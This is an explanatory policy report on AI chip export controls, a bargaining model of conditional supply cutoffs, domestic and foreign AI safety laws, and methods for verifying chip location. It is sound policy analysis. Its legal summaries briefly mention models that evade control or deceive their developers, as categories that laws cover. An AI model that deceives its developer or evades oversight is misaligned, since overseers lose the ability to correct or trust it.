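# Verifying AI development standards at home and enforcing them abroad with export controls

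## What verification and export controls are, and when a threat to cut off supply works

An AI development standard is a rule on how companies may train, test, secure or release AI systems. For example, a government might bar developers from releasing a model until outside experts have tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Verification means gathering evidence, beyond the developer's own word, that the developer is following the rule. An export control is a legal requirement to get a government license before sending goods, software or technology abroad. Developers in most countries depend on specialized chips from a handful of suppliers, so the governments with authority over those suppliers could use export controls to make a country's access to chips depend on how it regulates AI.

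A government that wants its standard to apply abroad has to set the standard, check that its own developers follow it, and press other states to adopt it. Each task requires different powers. Officials need legal authority to set a standard, and enough technical knowledge to write a rule that an outsider can check. They need access to companies to check compliance at home, and domestic courts can compel that access. No court can order a foreign government to legislate, so pressure abroad depends on having something the other state wants.

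Export controls also serve a different aim, which is to deny a rival a capability. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, quotes the remark. Under such a policy, no rule China could adopt would get it the chips. A sender (the state that applies trade pressure) that wants the target to adopt a standard has to offer terms the target can meet, and then keep to them.

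### Grades of evidence

Suppose a rule requires developers to notify the government of any model they train with more than a stated amount of compute (computing power, counted in operations or in chips) and to run certain safety tests on it. The easiest evidence to collect is self-report, in which the developer states in a letter that it has complied. Self-report misses whatever the developer hides or has failed to notice. Chip manufacturing has the same weakness. After the US revised its chip controls in October 2023, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explained that foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, had no tool for screening a customer's design file against the US performance limits. They relied mainly on what customers told them. The revised rules required a foundry to investigate further when a design had more than 50 billion transistors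 and used high-bandwidth memory.

In a document audit, an independent auditor checks training logs, chip invoices, electricity bills and test results for contradictions. The auditor can catch careless lies this way, but will miss unrecorded work and false records that agree with one another.

Testing relies less on paperwork, since the examiner runs the model and observes its behavior. But the examiner can test only what the developer hands over, which may differ from the version in use. A good result on a set of dangerous questions also gives little information about how the developer trained the model or how well it guards the model's files.

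Inspectors who visit a data center can compare the equipment with what the company declared and question the staff. International inspectors have long done this for nuclear material (see "Nuclear exports and the demand for international inspections"). Inspectors don't see undeclared sites or anything that happens between visits. AI poses a further difficulty because a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing.

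Between site visits, remote technical monitoring can use hardware or software at the site to continuously report where chips are or how heavily they are being used. It misses chips outside the scheme, and its reports are unreliable if someone has tampered with the devices. Even an accurate measurement of how much a cluster computed does not show whether the resulting model is safe.

Regulators usually combine these methods. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US rule on certain chip sales to China, is an example. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The exporter certifies the chip's specifications and supplies shipment figures. Before each shipment leaves, a US laboratory with no financial interest in the deal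 tests a sample it picks itself. BIS says it will also routinely check the certifications. The evidence is strongest on the chip's performance, which a laboratory can measure before the chip leaves the country. Evidence on what happens after delivery is weaker and comes from the application, which describes the buyer's security measures and know-your-customer checks (finding out who its customers are and how they will use the product) and lists remote users from China and seven other places.

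### How an export license works

An American exporter begins by classifying its product. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that may need a license, each under a code number. Whether a sale needs a license depends largely on the destination. The exporter also has to ask who will use the product and for what, because end-user and end-use controls can require a license even for goods not on the list. A separate control covers services by American people and firms. CSIS says the US extended it in October 2022 to any support for advanced chip production in China.

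The main end-user control is the Entity List. BIS adds foreign companies, people or institutions to the list when it judges that their activities are contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, and exporters then need a license to supply them. The telecommunications company Huawei and the memory-chip maker YMTC are on the list.

Whether a license requirement blocks a sale depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to each kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. CSET's analysis of the October 2023 rules found that BIS would probably refuse a license to sell an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, to China or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably approve the same sale to a Saudi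 subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. A change of review policy can therefore matter as much as a change to the list. In January 2026 BIS kept the license requirement for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China but moved them from presumed denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter met the conditions described above. Those conditions cover US supply, military use and access to the hardware, but not the buyer's own testing of its models.

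### Total processing performance

Since October 2023, BIS has used total processing performance (TPP) to measure chips' power when deciding which ones to control. According to CSET, the exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles). The exporter repeats this for every bit length the chip supports and keeps the highest result. A hypothetical chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. If it performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, the score is again 4,800, so the designer can't lower it by quoting the chip's speed on shorter numbers.

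The 2023 rules required a license for data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To cover weaker chips that a buyer could use in bulk, without covering old or consumer products, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced logic circuits. A data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needs a license if its density is at least 5.92. For example, an imaginary chip with a TPP of 3,000 and 500 square millimeters of logic has a density of 6, so it needs an ordinary license for controlled destinations. A chip with the same TPP but 750 square millimeters of logic has a density of 4 and qualifies for a lighter procedure. Designers cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work among small chips on one circuit board, because the calculation covers the whole board.

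TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, so the January 2026 rule sets two ceilings for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Regulators also use TPP to measure quantity. An applicant for an AI chip license must state the total TPP of all the chips in each item, according to the copy of the federal rules that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026.

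### Reaching goods made abroad

Most advanced chips are made in factories outside the United States, where US export law would not ordinarily apply. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to these chips through the technology and tools that the factories use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate product of using a technology or a piece of software. A foreign-made item can come under US rules because its maker used either specified technology or software that is subject to US controls, or essential equipment that is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software.

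Besides the item's origin, the rule also considers its destination or the parties involved. The advanced computing version applies only if the item is a controlled chip or a product containing one, and the seller knows it is going to a listed country or to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Entity List version covers any kind of item if the seller knows that a specially marked company on the list is a party to the deal or will build the item into its own products.

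If a Taiwanese foundry makes wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) on machines built with listed US technology, it needs a US license to deliver them to a marked Chinese company, even though no American handles them. The requirement also covers unfinished wafers, according to the questions and answers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, and most applications of this kind face a presumption of denial. The foundry has a practical reason to obey, since it needs American tools and customers for the rest of its business.

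BIS has expanded the rule several times. In December 2024, it extended the rule to certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin chip, and it counted any chip made with US machines as US-origin. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip in the world.

### Why chips and chipmaking tools are the usual lever

Chips are physical goods that officials can count, unlike algorithms and model files, which can cross a border over the internet. AI developers need chips in very large numbers, and few firms make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, leads in designing AI chips, and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* named only two manufacturers able to produce such designs, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Both depend on a small group of toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the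 United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The US therefore shares its strong position with allied suppliers. Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to be sure China could not simply buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. Allied governments can add items to their own control lists, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. But CSIS found that none of them had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that their powers against named companies were weaker than those the US has under the Entity List.

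### When conditional denial works

A threat to cut off supply unless a state adopts a standard is a bargain, and a simple inequality describes the target's side of it. The target complies if

cost of complying < p × V × (1 − s)

where p is the chance that the sender finds a breach and punishes it, V is the value of the supply to the target, and s is the share of the supply that the target can replace from elsewhere.

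In this example, which uses invented numbers, the target would lose 10 by complying. The supply is worth 40 to the target, which can replace half of it, so s is 0.5 and the target would lose 20 in a cutoff. If p is 0.4, the expected loss from cheating is 8, which is less than 10, so the target refuses. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 14, so the target complies. The two losses are equal when p is 0.5.

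In this model, better verification can make up for weak leverage, but only up to a point. If the target can replace 80 percent of the supply, it loses only 8 even when punishment is certain, so no inspection system will persuade it to comply. Good detection also helps little if the sender is unwilling to act on it. A sender that finds 80 percent of breaches but punishes only half of those is back at p = 0.4.

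The inequality also assumes that a target that complies keeps its supply. Suppose the target, facing p = 0.7, sees a 0.3 chance of losing the chips even if it complies fully. Compliance then lowers its risk by only 0.4, which is worth 8, too little to make it comply. Confusing the two aims of export controls does real damage here, because a target that believes the sender means to hold it back in any case has no reason to comply.

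The sender's threat is credible if the sender expects to gain more by carrying it out than it would lose from forgone sales and retaliation. The sender weighs these after the breach, when the threat has already failed once. A state that wants to deny its rival the goods meets this condition fairly easily, because the cutoff itself achieves its goal. When commenters warned that China might answer the chip controls with restrictions of its own, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that such concerns "cannot deter BIS" from protecting national security. A state that only wants a standard adopted gains little from the cutoff beyond a reputation for carrying out its threats, so it may well hesitate.

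Cutting off supply can provoke serious retaliation and lose a country many sales. China has given itself powers much like the American ones, including its own version of the Entity List, and has retaliated with controls on minerals (see "US chip controls on China and China's controls on minerals"). The US has limited its lost sales by restricting only the more advanced chips. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Stopping those sales would now cost the government revenue, which gives it a new reason to allow them.

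Political scientists reached related conclusions before the dispute over AI chips. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that states are most willing to sanction adversaries, but that adversaries concede least because they expect further disputes and fear that conceding now will weaken them in the next one. In the terms used here, rivalry raises the cost of complying. In "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003), he added that a successful threat often ends the dispute before the sender imposes anything. Lists of imposed sanctions therefore contain too many failures, and any set of famous cases calls for similar caution. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) traces leverage to the few hubs that many global networks run through. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what others do or to shut them out. Watching raises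 p, and a hub with no good alternative keeps s low.

But s is not fixed, because a cutoff gives the target and its suppliers a reason to develop alternatives to the hub. BIS said in 2023 that it had aimed its controls at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make, but conceded in the same reply that the controls might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill the gap.

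## Checking AI developers at home: audits, filings and inspection powers

Most laws on advanced AI rely heavily on what developers say about themselves. California and New York require the largest developers to write a safety plan, publish it and report serious incidents. Illinois will add a yearly outside audit from 2028. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, and Chinese regulators review a model before the public can use it. The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A government will have trouble asking another state for evidence of compliance that it doesn't collect from its own developers.

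### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

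A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds for action. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

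SB 53 also covers some activity before release. The framework has to address internal use, meaning use of a model by the company's own staff. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. But the developer doesn't need permission to start a training run, and the law doesn't require any particular test during one.

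California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a data center or run a model. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a hypothetical developer that brings in $20 billion a year.

Even deciding who is covered depends on the developers, because they know how much compute they used and outsiders usually have to estimate it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. That is probably an undercount, since companies seldom publish how much compute they used. The legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider,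 in its yearly review of the definitions, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Employees are the law's main source of evidence beyond company statements. A developer may not punish staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

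### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that its duties were too broad and too vague. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law. The two laws now have the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers must file disclosures, publish detailed risk documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). They have 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul's office put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

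The biggest difference between New York's law and California's is who supervises developers. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write detailed rules under the act, so it could make a vague duty specific without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act's thresholds match California's. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies its main owners and contacts. The state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

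From January 2028, large developers must publish a framework like California's and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Since the framework covers internal use, the audit does too. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

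Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. CSIS found that California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, and that New York's legislators dropped theirs after fierce opposition.

A developer can satisfy Illinois's SB 315 by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal text requires independent audits at least as strict as SB 315's. Congress could still preempt the state's requirements.

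### California's voluntary auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognizes as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. Developers have one incentive to take part, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit to a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

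The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated running costs of $5 million to $10 million a year for the 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

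### Voluntary review in Washington

The Trump administration has opposed most state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The administration became more concerned about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release.

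The June 2, 2026 order is voluntary, and companies that join give the government access to their models before releasing them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a 30-day review of cyber risks, with a detailed framework due by August 1, and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

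This kind of testing gives officials better evidence than a filing does, but a company can decline to take part. The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is also unenforceable. The federal government does have compulsory powers under other laws. Ten days after the June order, it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models (see "The June 2026 license requirement for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5").

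Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers committed to publishing and following safety frameworks. CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B minus for keeping those commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Advocacy groups produced both sets of grades, largely from public information, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little could score badly.

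### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, and Epoch AI counted about fifteen models between the two in May 2026.

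Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The risks include large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights, which the American state laws do not cover. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. Industry objected that this requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

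Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model using its programming interface or source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

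The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined up to this amount for refusing access or giving misleading information, as well as for breaching its main duties. For the imaginary company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. The better-known maximum of 7 percent applies to banned uses of AI.

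The duties take effect mainly when a model goes on the EU market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, so officials may learn of a model during training. But the duties mostly do not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories abroad.

### China

China's rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, with no compute threshold. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every such service must pass a security assessment and be filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch, and that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing numbers. The regulator can fine a provider, blacklist it or suspend its service.

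The assessment focuses on a model's outputs. In *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. Providers may run the test themselves or hire someone to do it. Answers are judged on political content as well as issues such as discrimination and privacy. A company that trains a model but never offers it to the public does not have to file.

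The number of filings shows that China applies the requirement widely, but it is poor evidence of how strict the review is because it doesn't include how many applicants failed or how long applicants waited.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | What they must show | Who checks | Reach before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million revenue | Own framework, release reports, incidents | State reviews filings; no audit | Summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
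| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Competence and independence | Government Operations Agency | None; no developer has to hire an auditor | Removal from the state's list or registry |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Disclosures, own framework, incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework covers development | $1 million, then $3 million |
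| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus ownership filing | Independent auditor hired by the developer | Audit covers rules on internal use | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US order of June 2026 | Companies that volunteer | Access to the model | Federal government | Review before release | None |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated | Evaluations, risk reduction, security, incidents | European Commission and its experts | Notice of large training runs | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
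| China | Generative AI services for the public | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration | Approval before public release | Fine, suspension or blacklisting |

### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, nor does it let the state assign one.

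Auditors may also want jobs with the companies they examine. California's AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from seeking or accepting a job with a client while taking part in the audit. An earlier version would have extended the ban until 12 months after the audit.

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one, so a strict ban could leave too few auditors. The EU code's exception for developers who cannot find qualified evaluators suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

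The Commission can appoint its own experts, which avoids the problem of developers choosing their own examiners. But it then has to find those experts and decide which models are worth their time.

### Access and trade secrets

An auditor needs to see the material a developer most wants to protect, such as unreleased test results and the design of its safeguards. A leak could help competitors or someone trying to get around those safeguards. Illinois gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. In return, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

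The act does not specify whether the auditor may run the model. An auditor who can only read the company's test reports cannot repeat a test whose result looks doubtful.

Officials may see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why. The state agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions in that version too. They could learn that the auditor found a deviation without learning exactly what it was.

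### What an auditor can measure

In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards".

Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that doubles a novice's success rate on simulated laboratory tasks, and another promises "appropriate measures" if a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. If each releases a model that triples the success rate, the auditor can show from the test results that the first company broke its promise. The second can argue that the help was not meaningful, or that its measures were appropriate. Because a company can be fined for breaking its framework, the law gives it a reason to write a vague one.

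A regulator could remove that incentive by writing a common test. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher one for advanced safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has no such commission, and each verification organization proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for recognition. Two organizations could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model.

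Common tests are hard to write because researchers have not settled how a test score relates to real danger. A model that answers 80 percent of difficult virology questions might or might not help someone produce a virus. China's 90 percent pass mark is easy to check, but the test measures whether answers are acceptable to the authorities. An inspector can learn little from a high score about whether the model could escape its developer's control.

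### What self-reporting misses

OpenAI was late in telling Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. A government that relies on a company to report incidents learns of one only after the company notices it, decides it matters and reports it. A delay at any stage leaves officials less time to limit the damage.

The American state laws would have been little help to a government in Australia's position, because neither California's nor Illinois's provides for telling a foreign government. Both require developers to report to state agencies, which may forward the reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government.

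They also define a reportable incident narrowly. An intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Under the provision on stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, a developer must report a theft only if someone is hurt. The EU's code is broader. It gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

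Shorter deadlines for reporting incidents help only up to a point. California gives a developer 15 days after it discovers an incident, while Illinois gives it 72 hours after it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Both deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report an incident late without missing the deadline. Whistleblowers and outside testers can reveal problems sooner. Fines for late reports give companies a reason to look for problems only if officials can later establish what the company knew and when.

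### Whether domestic rules weaken a state against its rivals

For years, leading American developers argued that they could not slow down because China would not. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" so that the United States can win the race. On this view, a safety rule takes time and money from the country that adopts it but not from its rival. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject this argument but grant that heavy rules can freeze a fast-moving field and protect established companies. They see Europe's lack of frontier developers as a warning, though they also attribute it to limited venture capital.

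Their main reply is that China already regulates AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms date from 2021 and its generative AI measures from 2023, and its developers have kept advancing under pre-release review. They add that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington approved limited sales, though the chip was better than the Chinese alternatives. They doubt that a country that put winning the AI race above everything else would turn it down. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in June 2026 endorsed mandatory pre-release testing and government power to block unsafe models.

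This evidence refutes the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but it is less useful for estimating how much American safety rules would burden developers. A review that deals mostly with content does not show how much time a developer would lose to extensive testing for whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control. The H200 decision can also be explained as a way of competing, in which Beijing accepted weaker chips now to build an industry that Washington cannot cut off later.

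The burden on developers depends on what a rule requires. SB 53 mostly requires documents that, according to CSIS, the major developers already produce. A review before release is more demanding. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and begins a 30-day review only after training ends, its lead in released products falls to about five months. But its lead in research need not shrink, because its researchers can use the model during the review and start training the next one. Stopping all training for 30 days would be much more burdensome.

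Some safety duties can strengthen a state's position. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and the EU's cybersecurity duty serves the same purpose. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run almost for free, so a government worried about losing its lead has good reason to check that developers carry out these measures.

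The disadvantage also shrinks when other countries adopt similar rules, which can happen without trade pressure. CSIS compared nine texts, including American state bills, the EU's code and voluntary industry commitments. All called for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS attributes the overlap to the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advising governments in several places, and doubts that the EU exported its model. But none of the nine was a Chinese law, so the comparison does not show whether standards would spread as easily between rivals.

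## Verifying where AI chips are and what they compute

Officials who doubt a developer's reported compute use could check it against the developer's hardware. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for months, so a government that knows where the chips are, who controls them and what they are running has evidence besides the developer's own report. A government that exports chips needs much the same information to tell whether a foreign buyer is complying with its license.

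*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of checks. End-location verification establishes whether a chip is still where it is allowed to be, end-user verification establishes who has bought or rented it, and end-use verification establishes what they are doing with it. The paper rates ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald think the US could put in place within about a year by how hard they would be to evade. These ratings are judgments, not test results. A method rated "high" would be hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with links to a state, while a moderately resourced buyer could defeat one rated "low".

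| Method | What it shows | Who would run it | Main cost | Readiness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Recorded path from maker to buyer | BIS, exporter or auditor | Staff time | Adapts existing practice | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a site | BIS or auditor | Travel, staff, access to the site | In use | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Chips remain at a site | BIS or auditor | Installing secure cameras | Adapts existing practice | Medium |
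| Video walkthrough | Chips are at a site that day | BIS or auditor | Time of the site's staff | Adapts existing practice | Medium |
| Random return requests | Owner can produce a chosen chip quickly | BIS or auditor | Storage and trained staff at embassies | New | High |
| Response-time checks | Chip is within a certain distance of a server | Chipmaker, at BIS's request | Up to $12.5 million a year for servers | New | High |
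| Enhanced customer checks | Who owns and controls the buyer | Exporter or auditor | Screening services | In use | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Exporter did its checks properly | Auditor and BIS | Audit fees | Adapts existing practice | Medium |
| Line-of-business checks | Declared use fits the buyer's business | Auditor | Local expertise | Adapts existing practice | Low |
| Cloud compute audits | How much compute each customer used | Cloud provider, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Access to sensitive records | New | Medium |

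BIS could not run all of this itself. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close its resource gap. They would therefore have exporters and BIS-accredited auditors do much of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. An exporter that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest much like that of an auditor paid by the developer it audits.

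### Timing a chip's reply

Modern AI chips hold a unique cryptographic key with which they can prove their identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how officials could use the key to locate a chip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with its authenticated identity. The server also times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and back, so

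maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server within 12 milliseconds is at most 1,200 km away from it, and probably much closer, since cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. If the server is in Singapore, a 12-millisecond response rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A server in Hanoi could rule out China only if the response came back in well under 2 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km from the city. Governments would therefore need many servers close to the places that worry them most.

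A quick reply can confirm that a chip is near a server, but a slow one doesn't prove that the chip has gone elsewhere, because network congestion can delay a reply even from the next building. An overdue reply still gives officials a reason to send an inspector.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip) would cost under $1 million, and that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. For a hypothetical one million chips, the highest server estimate works out to $12.50 per chip a year. Researchers have already demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100.

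Chips can reply only after someone has installed and connected them, so the method cannot locate them during shipping and storage. According to Transformer, most smuggling happens during those stages. The check can still expose the diversion later if officials have a record of where the chip should be, because a diverted chip will not reply from its approved site.

The "high" rating looks generous if the buyer has a government's help. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat the checks. They think location reporting would probably require chips with better protection against tampering than current ones have, since the method depends on keeping each chip's key secret.

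### Inspections and a register of chips

Physical inspections could begin immediately because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave. Inspections are politically difficult because a state has to let foreigners into buildings that hold some of its most valuable secrets.

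Before a visit, under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the company sends inspectors its export license, a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors then check a random sample. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing and they look for n of them, their chance of finding at least one gap is approximately

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips at a site are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 60 have a 95 percent chance of discovering the loss, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 1 percent are missing, the same sample gives them a 45 percent chance, and they would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95 percent.

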